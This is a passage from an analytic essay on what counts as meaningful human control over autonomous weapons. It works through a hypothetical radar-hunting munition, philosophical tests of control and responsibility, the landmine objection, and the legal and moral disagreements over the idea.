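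In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) give people three roles in controlling weapons. People must prevent a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, and they must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. They must also make the decisions that affect people's lives, because those decisions require a moral agent and a machine is not one.

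A commander who withholds the radar-hunting weapon fills all three roles: acting as a safeguard, bearing criminal responsibility, and deciding whether people live or die. A commander who launches it without a radio link cannot act as a safeguard once it is in the air. If it then makes a bizarre mistake, the commander may escape criminal responsibility by plausibly arguing that nobody could have foreseen it. The commander has decided to attack radars, but nobody has decided whether the crew of the particular radar it attacks should live or die.

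For these reasons, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the Dutch government's idea that control during planning can be enough, at least for weapons that search for targets. Their example is the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli radar-hunting weapon. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) reports that it can stay in the air for up to nine hours. During that time the enemy could move a radar from an empty hillside to a school. The attacking state would still owe the schoolchildren a duty of care, but none of its people could act on it.

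They support this with a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order the commander can give that meets two conditions:

- If the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the commander did not give the order, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The power to refuse secures only the second condition. If the commander does not launch the radar hunter, it will not hit the weather station. But ordering the launch is not enough to make the weapon hit the station or reliably avoid it. The commander also needs to know how the weapon will behave in the valley.

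The test is less demanding than it sounds because Himmelreich allows the outcome to be a probability. In the narrow area of the earlier worked example, the weapon had a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least three radars and about a 5 per cent chance of hitting a civilian truck. A commander who launches it there on good evidence controls which risk the force takes but not the result, and the same is true of an artillery officer. But the commander's control depends on the valley still resembling the staff's description in the ways that matter.

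Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) rests more on moral judgement. It argues that people should control individual attacks because deciding to kill requires the ability to apply broad principles to a particular case, and because empathy can restrain the person deciding.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky make a version of the moral argument that puts the freedom to refuse at the centre of human control. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. Shany and Shereshevsky retell George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War of an enemy soldier who ran along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like shooting a man in that state. An autonomous weapon that had recognised the man as a lawful target would have fired.

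This freedom differs from the one the commander has before launch, which is to spare every radar crew in the valley by withholding the weapon. The commander cannot spare only the crew whose members turn out to be bathing in the river. Shany and Shereshevsky also fear that autonomous weapons will use as much force as the law allows. This concern is less convincing, because a commander can limit the radar hunter to three strikes when ten would be lawful. They accept that a weapon designed to show restraint would weaken their argument, and that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh it.

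### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), an influential attempt to define control, adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while someone outside needs help lacks this control, because even a very good reason would not change his behaviour.

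Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over autonomous systems. One, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system that meets this condition would have behaved differently if the facts had been different in a way that mattered to those people.

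A system can give the right answers and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs, apparently without error. It had learned to look for snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A radar-hunting weapon that relied on the background would also fail, even if it had hit every radar in its trials.

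Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person, somewhere between design and use, who understands what the system can do and can properly bear responsibility for it. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to respond to anything at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander may be unable to influence the radar hunter when it dives and still be responsible for having launched it.

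| Decision | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the weapon because refugees are on the road | Met, if the commander would have launched over an empty road | Met |
| Withhold every autonomous weapon out of habit | Not met, because no facts would change the decision | Met only if the commander knows what the weapons can do |
| Launch within limits that suit the valley | Met while the valley stays as expected | Met |
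| Launch without knowing what might trigger a strike | Not met | Partly met: the commander knowingly took the risk but did not understand the weapon |

Refusing an autonomous weapon does not automatically count as meaningful human control. A commander who rejects every such weapon out of habit prevents them from striking anything, but would also reject one that was the safest way to save a surrounded unit.

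When a commander approves a weapon, the option to refuse does more to meet the tracing condition than the tracking condition. Because the commander could have said no, there is someone to hold responsible. Fischer and Ravizza's theory similarly holds people responsible when they settle an important matter by tossing a coin, because they chose a random method. But the option to leave the radar hunter on its launcher does not make it better at recognising a weather station, just as choosing to toss a coin does not make the coin sensitive to reasons.

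Limits on how the weapon is used can partly make up for what it cannot recognise. The commander wants to avoid civilian radars, but the weapon may be unable to distinguish them from military ones. If it searches only an area that the staff know contains no civilian radars, the commander and the weapon together still behave as the commander's reasons require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to the whole system of people and machines, so this behaviour counts towards meeting those conditions.

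More distant reasons are harder to satisfy. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the two conditions to AI agents, warns that a system can track a person's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track the more distant ones. Suppose that at eleven o'clock headquarters cancels the flight through the valley, and at midnight the radar hunter destroys a military radar of the right model in the permitted area. The weapon has done what the commander specified, but the commander wanted the radar destroyed only so that the aircraft could cross.

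The theory leaves open whose reasons a weapon should track when the commander, the government and the designers want different things, and a weapon could meet both conditions while serving a bad cause. Two people who accept the theory could therefore still disagree about the radar hunter because they differ on which reasons are relevant.

### The landmine objection

The power to refuse a weapon is not enough for meaningful human control. Every weapon can be refused, so this standard can't help decide which weapons to forbid. It would imply that a soldier who buried a mine still controlled it ten years later, when a farmer stepped on it, because the soldier could have declined to lay it. It would also imply that whoever released a cloud of poison gas controlled the cloud.

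States have long treated mines as a problem of control. Human Rights Watch points to the 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines, which required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". If control came from having been free not to lay the mine, it could never cease, because the person would always have had that choice. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty banned anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Soldiers could choose not to lay either kind, so this freedom cannot explain why states banned only one.

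The best reply concedes that the option to refuse a weapon is not enough by itself. To shape later events, the choice must be informed and combined with effective limits. The person who buries an ordinary mine does not know who will step on it and sets no limit on when that can happen. The people who placed the CAPTOR mine described earlier, in water too deep for civilian traffic, had a much better idea of what it would sink, although they could not intervene either.

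To test the reply, suppose the commander launches the radar hunter at 10 p.m. It may search only the uninhabited end of the valley, strike only one model of radar, make at most three strikes, and fly until 12:30 a.m. At midnight it detects a signal matching that model.

If the valley is still as the staff described it, the commander's decision still governs what happens. The weapon is where the commander allowed it to be, and it can strike only what the commander accepted as a target. A two-hour delay does not seem enough to remove human control of the strike, since a mission planner might choose a cruise missile's target just as long in advance.

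A family fleeing the town might stop to sleep beside a radar truck at a quarter past eleven. The limits would still prevent the weapon from moving to the road or making a fourth strike, but the decision at ten o'clock did not account for the family. An operator who is watching and has a working link could still respond to their presence. Without such an operator, the commander controls where and how often the weapon strikes, but not whether it kills the family.

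In a third version, the enemy jams satellite navigation and the weapon drifts towards the town. The limits then exist only in the mission plan, and the commander has little more control than the soldier who laid the mine.

Control therefore weakens with time, at a rate that depends on the place. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to have its effect and what could go wrong in between. If *q* is the chance that something important in the surroundings changes in any ten-minute period, and periods are independent, the chance that the commander's information is still accurate after *n* periods is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The figures below are illustrative.

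| Time since launch | Busy valley (*q* = 5%) | Empty sea (*q* = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 90% | 99.8% |
| 2 hours | 54% | 98.8% |
| 9 hours | 6% | 94.7% |

After two hours over the busy valley, the information behind the commander's approval has about an even chance of being out of date. Over the sea, it would still be reliable after nine hours. The reply to the landmine objection therefore works for short flights and stable places, but not for a long flight over a busy valley unless someone keeps watching and can stop the weapon.

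### What would make the option substantive

Refusing a weapon is more than a formality only if the decision responds to the right reasons and the person who makes it can fairly be held responsible for it.

The commander needs adequate information about the mission, the weapon and the place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a duty to check in advance. In their example, a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system should find out before take-off, or have someone else find out, whether the system will allow the right response in an emergency. It will be too late to check once the aircraft is about to collide. Designers must build the system so that users can check this. If the manufacturer will not disclose which signals trigger the radar hunter, it has taken part of the decision away from the commander.

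A commander must also have a usable alternative. Miller's commander can compare the anti-tank weapon with attack helicopters, and might prefer to keep the helicopters for the towns, where their pilots are better at telling soldiers from civilians. A commander whose only other option is to abandon a surrounded unit can still refuse the weapon, but that decision depends much more on the danger to the unit than on the weapon's faults.

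Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a well-known case in which a captain tells a traveller called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if Jim refuses. Jim has a choice, but the responsibility traces back to the captain, who made every option terrible. Similarly, if senior officials buy nothing but radar hunters and then leave the decision to the commander in the valley, they bear much of the responsibility for a bad launch.

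The commander needs authority to refuse a weapon without being punished. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, coercive threats can excuse people from responsibility because they override the reasons that should decide the matter. A threat to someone's career is milder but has a similar effect, and officers in the surveys described earlier were sometimes willing to approve technology they did not trust. Superiors may still ask a commander to explain a refusal, because a commander who is never questioned could refuse out of prejudice as easily as out of care, but they should be just as ready to question an approval.

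Finally, someone has to decide again when conditions change. An operator could do this by watching the valley and recalling the weapon if necessary. A force without a reliable link could replace one two-hour flight with six twenty-minute flights and check the valley before each, so that no change would go unnoticed for more than twenty minutes. This would require more launches and leave gaps between flights when the radars could operate safely.

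*Meaningful Human Command* proposes another method, advance control directives. Before deployment, commanders would record what they want an autonomous system to do in particular circumstances, somewhat as patients leave instructions for their doctors. A directive could require the radar hunter to stop if it lost track of its position or lost its link. It could not cover a change that nobody anticipated, or one that the weapon's sensors cannot detect, such as a family asleep beside a truck.

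### When the alternative disappears

In many of the situations for which armed forces want autonomy, these conditions are hardest to meet.

Speed can leave an operator too little time to decide whether to refuse a strike. Trabucco imagines a Reaper drone that finds enemy soldiers in a vehicle heading for a residential area and asks its operator for permission to strike. The operator is still deciding when the opportunity is about to pass, so the drone fires and kills six civilians. The operator could have refused, but someone had designed or configured the drone to treat silence as consent. The drone would not have fired if it had treated silence as refusal, so the person who set that default had more control over the outcome than the operator did.

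A lack of reply cannot always count as refusal, because defences against incoming missiles may have no time to wait for permission. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore accept weaker control for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, as long as a person supervises them. In their 2019 report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, they propose that by default a person should choose each target, with internationally agreed exceptions for such defences. They consider meaningful control incompatible with a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. This rule would exclude the radar-hunting weapon without a communications link, even on a twenty-minute flight over empty ground. It is easier to enforce than a case-by-case judgement, but it may be stricter than their reasons for it require.

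Jamming stops an operator from recalling a weapon. Miller proposes deciding beforehand what a supervised weapon should do if it loses contact. If the mission would be lawful only with supervision, the weapon must stop attacking. If nobody can program such an instruction, the commander should plan as if there were no supervision. This is sound advice, but jamming is a major reason for giving weapons more autonomy, so an armed force may want the radar hunter most in the places where nobody could recall it.

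Dependence weakens the power to refuse more slowly. An armed force that replaces its pilots and jamming aircraft with autonomous weapons may find after ten years that it has no other way to suppress air defences. The commander could still refuse to use the radar-hunting weapon, but only by giving up the operation. Trabucco's account fits this situation well, because the purchase was the most important decision. But it may offer less reassurance than she would like, since the people who made that decision knew nothing about the circumstances of this operation.

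Dependence also makes it harder to stop using a weapon after it fails. Miller argues that the first unforeseeable accident may break no law, but a commander who lets it keep happening will struggle to call it unforeseeable. If investigators cannot explain what went wrong, commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or abandon it. An armed force with no replacement will be tempted to accept a poor explanation of the failure.

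A commander who has lost the alternative still has a legal duty to refuse an indiscriminate attack, even if the operation then fails. But the commander is then in a position like Jim's, and officials who foresaw the problem share the blame.

### Legal, moral and verbal disagreements

Some of this dispute is about existing law. Jensen argues that the rules on precautions require a particular analysis before an attack but not that a person carry it out, and that a machine might one day do it as well or better. The advocacy group Article 36 replies that the rules address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that these can only be people. The ICRC also believes that people must make the legal assessments. Jensen is right that states have not agreed on a separate requirement of human judgement for every target. Shany and Shereshevsky, who want such a requirement, acknowledge that an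 explicit one is hard to find in IHL, and look for support in the principle of humanity and in human rights law.

Other parts of the question are moral, such as whether someone ought to think about each crew before killing them. Lawyers could settle every question about Article 57, and engineers could reduce the error rate, without answering that. A person who believes that a machine may never decide to kill will not accept the twenty-minute flight over empty ground if the radar has a crew. Someone who cares mainly about how many people die may prefer that flight to a bombing raid, even if a pilot would have looked at the target.

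Some of the disagreement is only about the word "control". Human Rights Watch and the guest author could agree that people wrote the software, that the commander chose the area, and that nobody looked at the truck before the strike, yet still disagree about whether to call this human control. The guest author suggests that if arguments about dignity or public conscience are persuasive, states could require a minimum level of human involvement for those reasons, without presenting it as a condition of control.

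That would make the debate clearer, but the definition of "control" would still matter. If states adopted a treaty requiring "human control" without defining it, one government could say that its commander had met the requirement by approving the flight at ten o'clock, while another could say that the requirement still applied at midnight, when the family was asleep beside the truck and nobody was watching.
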